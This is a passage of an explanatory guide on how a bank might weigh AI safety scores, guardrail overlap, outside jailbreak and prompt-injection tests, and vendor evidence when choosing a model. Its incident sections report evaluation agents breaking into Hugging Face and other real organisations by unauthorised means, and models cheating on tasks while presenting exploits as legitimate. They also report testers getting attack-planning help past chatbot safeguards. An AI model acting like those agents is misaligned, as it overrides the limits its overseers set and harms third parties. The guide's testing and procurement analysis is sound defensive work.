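B has the better average, but A fails far less often in use because most of the harmful requests are for abusive messages. If the bank counts a leak as 100 times as bad as an abusive message, B is the better choice again. The two models tie at a weight of 60, so the bank only has to decide whether a leak is more or less than 60 times as bad as an abusive message.

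Using a ready-made severity scale could decide this comparison without anyone noticing. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), which presents a benchmark for voice assistants, gives threats to life a weight of 10, financial loss or fraud 5, failures towards vulnerable customers 4, privacy 2 and poor service 1. No failure on that scale counts more than ten times as much as another, so A would always win. The number of systems that looked riskier than a comparison system depended on which of nine sets of weights the benchmark's makers used.

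Rankings of real models can also change. Yu and colleagues combined the WildChat frequencies with refusal rates for 20 models, most of them from 2024. Across four categories (self-harm, hate, sexual content and violence), Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of harmful requests on average and Llama 3 8B refused 83%. But Opus refused only 69% of requests for sexual content, by far the most common category, while Llama refused 80%. Adding up the four categories gives about 20 failures per 1,000 requests for Opus and 14 for Llama. Yu and colleagues say their method preserves model rankings, but this is true only within a single category.

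Like AILuminate, the medical benchmark from Li and colleagues gives every category the same weight, so illegal organ harvesting affects the average as much as dangerous drug interactions. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of all requests, and drug interactions were its weakest category. A pharmacy would probably get many more questions about drug interactions than about organ harvesting, so it should look at the failure rate for drug interactions rather than the average.

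Frequent use can also make a popular model look dangerous. In an updated version of their paper, Yu and colleagues estimate the potential harm from chatbots' replies to American teenagers about suicide attempts. The total for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that for Claude Sonnet 5, although both gave replies below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. The estimate assumes that Sol's platform has 59% of users and Sonnet's has 3%. Per conversation, Sonnet's potential harm is about one and a half times Sol's. A public health official might care about the totals, but a school choosing one chatbot for its pupils should use the figure per conversation.

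### From failures to money

Yu and colleagues also estimate what copyright failures by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform in a year:

1. The platform handles about 3.6 million queries.
2. About 1% are jailbreak attempts, which makes 36,000.
3. The model fails on 0.6% of these, or 216.
4. About 0.2% of the failures lead to a legal claim, or 0.43 claims a year.
5. A typical award is $31,591, which gives about $14,000 a year.

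They round this to $10,000 and call it an illustration, not a prediction. Two of the inputs are probably wrong in opposite directions. The 1% covers all jailbreak attempts, and most of those presumably aren't meant to extract copyrighted text, so the true frequency should be lower.

The award figure, however, is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to rare, very large payouts. If nine awards were $10,000 and one was $1 million, this average would be about $16,000, while the ordinary average would be $109,000. Calculating an expected loss requires the ordinary average. Yu and colleagues put a severe award, two standard deviations above the typical one on the logarithmic scale, at $2.9 million. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the ordinary average is around $400,000 and the expected annual cost is about $175,000.

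The fourth step also makes this an estimate of the company's costs rather than the harm to authors. An author whose book the model reproduces may lose sales without suing. Similarly, a bank that counted only the leaks customers complained about would underestimate the harm to its customers.

### Adding the guardrail

The bank's system has both a model and a guardrail, and a harmful request succeeds only if both fail. Engineers call this defence in depth, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites nuclear power as an industry that relies on it. If the model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the guardrail misses 10%, then 0.5% get through, provided the two fail independently. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* describes a risk score that multiplies the effects of protections in this way, so two measures that each halve a likelihood together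 reduce it to a quarter.

Multiplying the two failure rates is correct only if the guardrail is no more likely to miss the requests the model fails on than other requests. But there is good reason to expect that both will often fail on the same requests. If a thief types "Give me Mrs Patel's balance," the model and the guardrail will probably both stop him. If he types "Mum's in hospital and wants to know whether her pension has arrived," both may let him through, because the message sounds like one from a worried son. The guardrail's 10% miss rate may have been measured mostly on blunt requests that the model would have refused anyway.

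The correct formula is:

joint failure rate = share of harmful requests the model complies with × share of those requests the guardrail misses

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the model complies with 500. If the guardrail misses 10% of those, 50 get through, and the joint failure rate is 0.5%. If it misses 60% of them, 300 get through, and the joint rate is 3%. The guardrail's overall miss rate would still be 10% if it missed 700 of the other 9,500 requests. From the separate rates alone, the bank can conclude only that the joint rate is between zero and 5%.

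Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an equivalent formula that uses the correlation r between the two kinds of failure, where p and q are the separate failure rates:

joint failure rate = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

With p at 5% and q at 10%, a correlation of 0.38 is enough to raise the joint rate from 0.5% to 3%.

Correlations of this size do occur between guardrails. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a set of fixed rules and several LLM judges on 560 agent actions that a guardrail should block. The table shows two pairs of these guardrails.

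| Pair | Miss rate of each alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Adding the second judge only halved the number of misses, although multiplying the judges' miss rates would predict a fall of about 90%. The median correlation between judges was 0.34 when Yang counted sending an action to a human as a catch and 0.43 when he counted it as a miss. Combining judges from different companies worked little better than combining judges from the same company.

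The same pattern appeared in ordinary software long ago. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training tend to make similar mistakes on the same hard cases.

Yang's fixed rules probably did well alongside a judge because they match patterns in the text and don't use a language model. But a guardrail can fail independently of the judge and still perform poorly. On cloud-computing actions, which the rules weren't written for, they missed 52.9%. Yang then added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rules' overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions sent to a human as misses. However, the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A vendor could truthfully advertise such an improvement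 to a bank even if it would make the bank's system no safer.

Yang's main test sets came from the project that built the rules, and no attacker adapted to the guardrails. On another team's test set, the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between failing together and failing independently. The experiment also measured pairs of guardrails, but the bank needs to know about a model paired with a guardrail. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around older open models. Wherever they had enough data to tell, estimates built from separate tests understated how often attacks on the whole system succeeded. For one set of harmless requests, the estimated refusal rate was 60%, but the system refused 83%.

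This is another reason for the bank to run the same harmful requests with the guardrail on and off. If the model complies with 5% of harmful requests, it would comply with about 50 out of 1,000. If the guardrail missed 30 of those 50, its estimated miss rate on these requests would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise but good enough to rule out a miss rate of 10%.

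The bank also has to avoid counting the guardrail twice. In one set of tests in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden actions in 82% of runs, and the action took effect in 41% of runs, so external checks let through about half of the attempts. The 41% already includes the effect of those checks, and multiplying it by their miss rate would make the risk look about half as large as it was.

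### Numbers the method can't supply

Rare harms are the hardest to count. If bank staff label 10,000 conversations and find no attempt to get another customer's details, the true frequency could still be as high as about 300 per million. Labelling ten times as many and still finding none would lower that upper limit to about 30 per million, but even 30 attempts per million could matter a lot if each resulting leak costs £100,000.

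The method also treats each request as a separate event with a fixed chance of failure, but a thief who is refused will reword the request and try again. Once a wording works, he can reuse it, so the failure rate on his requests is no longer the one the bank measured.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can rule out misuse only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Most people who attack a bank's chatbot won't be better than professional testers, but a few might be.

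Some harms have no failure rate because nobody has written a test for them. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for known risks, and just two look for unforeseen ones. Only 72 explicitly specify which risks they cover and which they leave out. If the bank leaves a harm out of its calculation because no benchmark covers it, the bank is in effect assuming that the harm cannot happen. It would be better to list the harm with its failure rate marked "unknown".

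### Whether rough inputs are worth multiplying

One objection is that a buyer who guesses the frequency and severity will get a meaningless answer that looks scientific. Errors can also multiply. If each of the five inputs to the copyright estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 243 in the worst case, or about 12 if the errors are independent and partly cancel. A board that saw only "$14,000" in a report couldn't tell how uncertain the figure was.

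The usual reply is to give ranges. The table shows how the bank might do this for leaks of customers' details, using invented figures for a million requests.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get another customer's details | 20 | 500 | 25 |
| Share the model complies with | 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Share of those the guardrail misses | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Cost of each leak | £20,000 | £200,000 | 10 |
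| Expected cost | £2,000 | £9,000,000 | 4,500 |

A range from £2,000 to £9 million is too wide to budget with. But it shows that the bank's biggest uncertainty is how often people will try, which no safety score measures. If a pilot narrowed that to between 80 and 120 attempts, the range would shrink to between £8,000 and about £2.2 million. Anyone who thinks £20,000 is too low for a leak can also change that figure and redo the calculation, which they can't do with a single safety score because its weights are already fixed.

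This reply seems right as long as the ranges reflect the real uncertainty and are reported with the result. Yu and colleagues also suggest multiplying the result by a safety margin, as engineers do when they design a bridge to carry more than its expected load. They would treat the benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound. That is sensible when attackers are likely to be better than the testers, but not always, because test requests can also be harder than the ones customers send.

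The bank may not need a narrow range. If it would refuse to launch over an expected loss of £1,000, it would refuse even on the low estimate. If it would accept an expected loss of £10 million, it can go ahead as far as this harm is concerned. It needs better numbers only if its limit falls in between.

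## What outside tests and incidents show about deployed systems

The bank's estimate for leaked account details is wide partly because it doesn't know how well its system would resist persistent attackers. In 2026, three outside organisations tested how well commercial models resist such attackers. In the same year, agents that developers were testing broke into real organisations' computers. The outside testers' results are more credible than a developer's because the testers weren't assessing their own work. But they measured different things, and some have commercial interests in the results.

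### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard reports the cost of getting past each model's safeguards. The team collected more than 60 jailbreak techniques that others had published and wrote software to combine them. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the team then tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models, in five fields that included chemical weapons and hacking. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

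| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's "hundredfold" gap is between Grok and the two models that withstood the attacks. Gemini cost about five times as much to break as Grok, but at most a fiftieth as much as either of the other two.

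About 2% of the random attacks on Gemini produced a universal jailbreak, compared with 46% of the expert-guided ones. The dollar figures assume an attacker with little skill who already has FAR.AI's software, so they could be too high for an expert and too low for someone who has to build the tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price.

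The $14,200 is a lower limit, because FAR.AI's search of those two models found nothing. If one in every 1,000 attacks of this kind worked on a model, there would be about a 22% chance that all 1,500 would fail, even if the attacks had been independent. They weren't, because they were all built from the same 60 or so techniques. FAR.AI also held some attacks back. Other outsiders found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards that summer.

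FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it had earlier helped test Anthropic's classifiers, and one of Anthropic's models tied for first place in its ranking. It also wants governments to use a minimum standard that it wrote. These possible conflicts of interest give little reason to doubt a result of 448 jailbreaks against none.

The bank shouldn't assume that the two strongest models would resist fraudsters equally well. Developers aim their strongest safeguards at weapons and hacking, and a request to help move someone's savings may not trigger them.

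### Four covert tests by the US government

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. The investigators used the ordinary commercial products, so they faced the same safeguards a paying customer would.

MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO chose the four products from survey and web-traffic data. GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack with explosives and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four products blocked the investigators at some point, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators still got usable information from each product in less than 12 hours.

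GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable" after its own research, site visits and consultations with experts, but nobody tested whether an attack would have succeeded. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that the plans contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps and a date when the expected event wasn't taking place.

The tests can't show which chatbot is safest, because GAO ran one test per product, gave the products different scenarios and withheld which product produced which result. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance. But the investigators succeeded in all four attempts, and they would have had only about a 5% chance of doing so if they could get past a popular chatbot's safeguards 47% of the time. So they could probably do it at least half the time on subjects like these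 with that spring's models.

All four companies replied that their products had improved since. OpenAI took the requests that had produced 325 of ChatGPT's responses, ran them on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers. GAO didn't independently verify this. Even if OpenAI is right, the comparison overstates the improvement, because the investigators had adapted their requests to the old model's answers and would have tried different ones against Astra.

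OpenAI's review also shows how a chatbot can have a low failure rate per response and still fail a test. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI found three responses that fell short of its policies. If those were among the 325, ChatGPT failed less than 1% of the time, which would look excellent in a published ranking. GAO judged the plan its investigators could put together at the end, and by that measure ChatGPT failed its only test. OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what investigators added from other sources and their own experience. The distinction matters because three bad answers could be the core of a plan or a minor part of it.

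Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had not compared the chatbots with ordinary web searches. The chatbots added a great deal to the danger if the same investigators would have needed three months to put together an equally good plan with a search engine, but almost nothing if they would have needed ten hours. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. Its tests are therefore good evidence that people can get past the safeguards, but weak evidence about how much harm follows.

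The companies' monitoring did little to interrupt GAO's testing. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it treats paid US accounts like GAO's as lower risk than free or foreign ones. That may be sensible on average, but an attacker could also be treated as lower risk by paying for a US account.

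GAO sells no AI products and doesn't depend on the companies for money. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, was already seeking legislation, which may have influenced the choice of subject more than the findings.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. The site has reports on 78 models, but not every model has been given every test. Gray Swan lists 54 models for its tests of chemical and biological safeguards and 20 for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task. It keeps the test items private. The table shows three of the newest models.

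| Model | Chemical safeguards broken in one attempt | Biological safeguards broken in one attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The gaps are much wider further down the tables. iAfrica reports that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and that Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse. Within 15 prompt injection attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

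A buyer should check how many attempts each figure allows. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 3.1% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 38%. Some targets evidently withstand repeated attempts while others fail quickly, so a buyer can't calculate one figure from the other.

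Results also depend on the attacker's skill. Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests, and one set of figures on its site covers 4,508 participants and 26 models. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, but together they did so more than 157,000 times. An average over all attempts is therefore a poor guide to what one of the better attackers could do to the bank.

Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a policy to avoid conflicts of interest. It needs this policy because it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its *Latest News* advertises a runtime guardrail, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users, and announces a $40 million funding round. Its *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* lists nine Anthropic system cards that its research informed. According to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security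 risks with advanced red teaming tools*, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and an OpenAI model has the lowest rate of cheating.

NVIDIA helped to develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, yet its model did worst on prompt injection, so the results don't simply favour Gray Swan's partners. However, the day after the launch, Gray Swan added prompt-injection results for a version of that model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is also the name of a Gray Swan product. If the label means that Gray Swan had hardened this version, the tracker now serves as advertising for Gray Swan's remedy for a weakness that it measured itself.

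### Where the rankings agree

The same two developers did well in FAR.AI's test and Gray Swan's test of cheating, although the two organizations tested different generations of models and different kinds of failure.

| Developer | FAR.AI, July: cost of a universal jailbreak | Gray Swan, December: runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: over $14,200 | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
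| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: over $14,200 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: $278 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5: $58 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on reward hacking. This could reflect more investment in safety overall, but two unrelated tests would pick the same top two of four developers one time in six, since there are only six possible pairs. The developer is also a poor guide to how a particular model will perform, as Google's two results show.

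FAR.AI's results are more fairly compared with Gray Swan's tests of chemical and biological safeguards, because both measure resistance to people seeking dangerous help. In both, OpenAI's models are harder to break than Google's. The gap looks much smaller in December, when a single attempt on Gemini 4 Neon succeeded two to four times as often as one on GPT-6.2 Astra. Google may have improved its safeguards, and FAR.AI's method may also exaggerate differences, because it counts an attack that works on 76% of requests as a universal jailbreak but doesn't count one that works on 74%.

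The agreement does not extend to prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol tied with Fable 5 in FAR.AI's test, but Schneier gives figures from the same month in which attackers hijacked Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. The rate was 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic assessed in the same system card as Fable 5, and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. In December, Google's models came first on this measure, with Anthropic's close behind. A bank choosing an assistant to read customers' emails would have been badly misled if it had treated Sol and Fable as equals because of their tie in FAR.AI's test.

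Rankings can also change within one test. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the networking company Cisco, covers tests of models on both single messages and longer conversations. The combined results ranked the models differently from either kind of test alone. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if buyers worry about attacks that other tests miss, but the finding is consistent with the large effect of extra attempts on Sol.

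The testers disagree most about how often models fail. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as workplace agents in 147 scenarios with hidden malicious instructions, and every model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, another security vendor. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a contest that Gray Swan designed with British and American government testers and several developers. The contest involved 13 models and more than 272,000 attacks, and no model was immune. Because the scenarios differ in how persuasive the hidden instructions are and how much the agent can do, a failure rate above 50% and one of 2% can both be correct, and the bank can't use either figure in its own risk calculation.

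### Agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can find and exploit real software flaws. *Your AIs Don't Do What You Want* says that both models were running with reduced refusals of hacking requests. The agents got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

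On 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating Three Real-World Incidents in Our Cybersecurity Evaluations*, which is cited in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported at the time that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* adds that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR and paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

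The prompt-injection results in GPT-5.6's system card measure whether a model obeys an attacker, so they don't show whether it will keep to authorised methods when nobody is attacking it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes how OpenAI trained one model to attack others and used its attacks to strengthen GPT-5.6. One type of attack that had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time on Sol. But nobody had attacked the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They were using means OpenAI hadn't authorised to pursue the task it had given them.

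The incident therefore shows that a model can do well on the reported tests and still fail in a way they didn't cover, which doesn't prove the card's figures wrong. Refusal tests would probably have missed it too, even with refusals fully on, because no user asked for anything forbidden. MIRI, a research nonprofit, quotes a study by Kunvar Thaman in which models wrote out a rationale in 72% of the episodes where they cheated, often presenting the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Gray Swan's test of cheating comes closer to this behaviour, though it uses ordinary tasks and later models.

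Anthropic attributed its own incidents to a misconfiguration that had connected Claude's supposed simulation to the real internet. This explains a lot, because a model that attacks what it takes to be a practice target is following instructions, and a person in the same position might have done the same. It doesn't explain everything, because an agent that encounters what looks like a real company's systems could stop and check. The UK test is also harder to dismiss as one company's faulty setup.

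The explanation should reassure the bank little, because its engineers will also make configuration mistakes and probably have less practice at isolating agents than Anthropic or OpenAI does. But the bank won't reduce its assistant's refusals or ask it to hack anything, so these incidents don't measure how often a customer-service agent would attack someone.

### What incident reports leave out

Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents, which they compile mainly from news stories and public submissions. A buyer might hope to count the entries for each model and choose the one with the fewest. The trouble is that the number of entries depends on three things:

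reported incidents = uses × harm rate × share of harms that become public

An assistant with more reported incidents can still have a lower incident rate. If assistant A has 20 reported incidents in 100 million conversations and assistant B has five in two million, the reported rates are 0.2 and 2.5 per million conversations, so B's is more than twelve times as high. If half of A's incidents became public because journalists watch A closely, but only a tenth of B's did, the true rates are 0.4 and 25 per million. Developers rarely publish the number of conversations in enough detail for this calculation, and nobody knows what share of harms becomes public.

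GAO's tests show how low that share might be. Its investigators spent hours getting help with attack plans from four of the most popular chatbots, and the companies didn't know about the study. If the investigators had been criminals who never carried out their plans, there would probably have been no public record of that help. Anthropic's incidents went back to April, but the public didn't learn about them until the end of July. A developer that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will also look worse in a database than one that doesn't search.

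Incident totals also depend on what a database counts. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident if the database counts victims, or 700 if it counts agents. A rising total from year to year could mean that models are getting more dangerous, that more people use them, or that reporters have become more interested.

Incident databases are much more useful for finding out what can go wrong. A single well-documented case proves that a type of failure happens outside the laboratory, and it often shows which controls failed and in what order. Before July, few banks would have listed the risk that an agent attacks another company to learn how the agent's work will be scored. A bank can now add that risk, mark its failure rate as unknown, and check whether its own agents could reach the internet.

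### Checking scores against later harm

Nobody yet knows whether models with better safety scores cause less harm in use. FAR.AI's leaderboard is less than six months old and Gray Swan's tracker is brand new, so there has not been time to compare their scores with a year of incidents. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 older benchmarks and singled out one, a medical benchmark, for its link to real outcomes. OpenAI's comparison of its models' behaviour in tests and in production came closer to what a buyer needs, but it measured whether the models respected warnings, not whether anyone was harmed.

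If one model leaked a customer's details once in every million conversations and another did so twice, researchers would need about 24 million conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Someone would also have to find the 70 or so leaks across both sets. Developers update their models every few months, so either model might change before the count was finished.

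The results could also mislead, because organisations are likely to give the models with the best scores the riskiest jobs, such as handling payments, and use those with poor scores for safer work, such as writing marketing copy. The safer models might then be involved in more serious incidents, which would make the scores look worthless or even harmful. Scores could also look more informative than they are if careful organisations both choose high-scoring models and install better guardrails.

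A large company could avoid this problem by running two models behind the same guardrails and randomly assigning each new conversation to one of them. The models would then have similar users and tasks on average, so a difference in harm would come from the models themselves. The company would learn which model was safer for its own customers, but it would take many such comparisons to show that a particular safety score predicts which model is safer. Most companies would also see too few serious leaks to compare the models. They could count milder failures instead, such as wrong advice that staff have to correct, but a model that gives less wrong advice won't necessarily leak fewer account details.

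## What evidence to require before choosing a model

Nobody has shown that models with better safety scores do less harm, so an organisation can't rely on a ranking alone to choose a model. It can still choose well if it first names the harms that matter in its own use, then decides what failure rate would rule a model out, and only then asks for evidence. If it looked at the results first, it would be tempted to set the limit at a level its favourite model passes.

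The US government has sometimes bought AI before clearly defining what it needed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviews 13 purchases by four federal agencies, including Maven, a military system that searches images for possible targets. The Defense Department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the new capabilities quickly. Officials then found that they couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

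An organisation can also end up with a model it never chose. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. The bank's payroll or accounting software could gain an assistant in the same way, so the bank should check the software it already uses as well as what it plans to buy.

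### Setting the limit

For its customer assistant, the bank might list four harms: revealing one customer's details to another, helping a fraudster move money, giving wrong advice about pensions, and turning away someone in distress. Each needs its own limit. Safety engineers already work this way. Yu and colleagues point out that engineers express an acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure. The bank can find its own target by running the frequency-and-severity calculation backwards:

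highest acceptable failure rate = acceptable yearly loss ÷ (attempts per year × cost of each failure)

Suppose the assistant will handle five million conversations a year, and 100 in every million will be attempts to get another customer's details. That makes 500 attempts a year. If each leak costs £100,000 and the bank will accept an expected loss of £50,000 a year, the model and guardrail together can let at most 0.1% of attempts succeed.

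To decide what loss is acceptable, the bank can look at what happens without the assistant. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, recommends in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that testers consider marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what people can already do by other means. If call-centre staff give out details in 1% of impersonation attempts and an assistant does so in 0.5%, the assistant may still give out details more often overall, because a thief can send it thousands of messages in a night. The Forum adds that absolute risk is sometimes the better measure, for example when a system shows harmful bias.

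Some limits on failure rates are too low to verify with any affordable test. If the bank could accept only one failure in a million attempts, it would need about three million tests without a failure to show that the assistant met that limit. In that case, the bank should remove the assistant's ability to cause the harm and test that the removal worked.

### The evidence to ask for

The table lists seven kinds of evidence.

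| Evidence | Question it answers | An adequate answer | What its absence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results for the exact version and settings on offer, with and without safeguards | Did the developer test the product that we would use? | Full version name, test date and settings, with failure rates on the same tasks with safeguards on and off | The published results may come from a different product |
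| Item-level results and uncertainty | What did the failures look like, and could the score be luck? | A verdict for each prompt, some full responses, the number of different scenarios and the margins of error | A 1% failure rate could consist of minor slips or serious harm |
| Outside testing and who paid for it | Has anyone independent checked the developer's claims? | Names, dates, funding, the access testers had, and whether the developer could edit the findings | The buyer is relying on the seller's word |
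| Guardrail error rates on the buyer's own traffic | How many attacks will it miss, and how many customers will it block? | Miss rate and false alarm rate from the same version at the same threshold, with the counts | The vendor's detection rate may not apply |
| Joint tests of model and guardrail | How often does harm get past both? | The same harmful requests, run with the guardrail on and off | The joint failure rate could be as high as the model's own |
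| Incident history | What has gone wrong, and how soon did customers hear? | Dates, causes and fixes, and how the vendor searches for incidents | There may have been no incidents, or nobody looked |
| Notice of changes | Will these results still hold next month? | Written notice before the model, safeguards or policies change, and time on the old version to retest | Every other result may go out of date without warning |

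A vendor can provide most of this, much of it from its system card, but the bank has to measure the guardrail on its own traffic and test the model and guardrail together. A missing item means the answer is unknown, not that the model is dangerous. If every candidate lacks the same item, the gap can't help the bank choose between them. The bank should decide in advance which gaps would stop the purchase. For an assistant with access to accounts, it could reasonably insist on the joint test and the notice of changes even if the vendor's other answers were excellent.

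It is best to secure these rights before signing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) needed software to help communities plan for disasters and used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. GAO reports that the terms of that contract left FEMA unable to require testing after the award. A bank that accepts a vendor's standard terms may likewise be unable to require testing when the model changes.

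### Writing an acceptance test

An acceptance test is one that a product must pass before the buyer commits to it. Guidance from the White House's budget office (OMB), which GAO summarises, encourages federal agencies to test AI before they award a contract. For independent evaluations, it calls for test data that the vendor can't access and that resembles the data the AI will handle in use as closely as possible. Both conditions on the test data make sense for a bank too.

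The bank's fraud and complaints staff are the best people to write the harmful requests, because they know what thieves and angry customers say. They can start from past cases with the names removed. Native speakers should write the test items in each language customers use. Small changes in wording can change the results a lot, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends several kinds of prompt for each task.

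The test items are hard to keep from a vendor that hosts the model, because every prompt passes through the vendor's servers. GSA wrote contract language that limits how vendors can access chats on USAi, its platform where federal staff can use several companies' models. The bank can ask for a similar term and a ban on training with its data. It should also replace some of the items before each retest, in case a few have leaked into training anyway.

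For every few harmful requests, the test needs a near-miss, which is a harmless request that looks suspicious. For example, a son whom the bank has authorised to manage his mother's account might ask, "Has Mum's pension arrived?" About 1,500 near-misses would be enough to measure a false alarm rate of around 1% to within half a percentage point, and the rate for ordinary customers should be lower.

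The bank should also give a few people several days to attack the system freely. It should record what they managed to do and how many hours it took, rather than include their results in the failure rate.

### Checking the judge

An automatic judge can score thousands of responses, but people have to check its scores separately for each model. Checking a sample isn't enough when the allowed failure rate is very low. Suppose the judge passes all 3,000 responses, and staff find no mistakes in a random 300 of them. Up to about 1% of the responses could still be failures that the judge missed, ten times the bank's limit of 0.1%.

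For leaks, the bank can avoid most of this problem by filling the test system with invented customers whose account numbers and addresses appear nowhere else. If one of these details turns up in a conversation with the wrong person, a text search will find it. The search won't catch a leak that contains none of them, such as "she spends a lot at the off-licence", so staff should still read as many responses as they can. Reading all 3,000 would take 50 hours at a minute each.

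There is no shortcut for identifying wrong pension advice, so two advisers should independently mark a sample of the answers and compare their marks before the bank relies on an AI judge to mark the rest. If the advisers often disagree, the bank needs clearer rules about what counts as a failure.

### Testing an agent

If the assistant can use tools, the bank should test complete tasks in a copy of its systems with fake accounts and a fake payment service. Testers should then check what happened in those systems rather than rely on what the assistant wrote.

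The test should include documents with hidden instructions in every format the assistant will read, because a detector like Sentinel may work on emails but not on spreadsheets. Other tasks should contain no attack but give the assistant a reason to exceed its authority, such as a deadline it can only meet by skipping an approval. Each task counts as one trial, however many steps it has, because the steps depend on each other.

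The copy also needs to be securely isolated from the internet. Agents attacked real organisations during tests by both OpenAI and Anthropic. The bank's engineers should therefore try to break out of the test system before they put an agent in it.

### How many tests

The number of tests needed depends on the claim they have to support. The table assumes independent tests and 95% confidence. The comparisons also assume 80% power, which means the test will detect a real difference between the models four times out of five.

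| Claim | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1%, no failures found | 300 |
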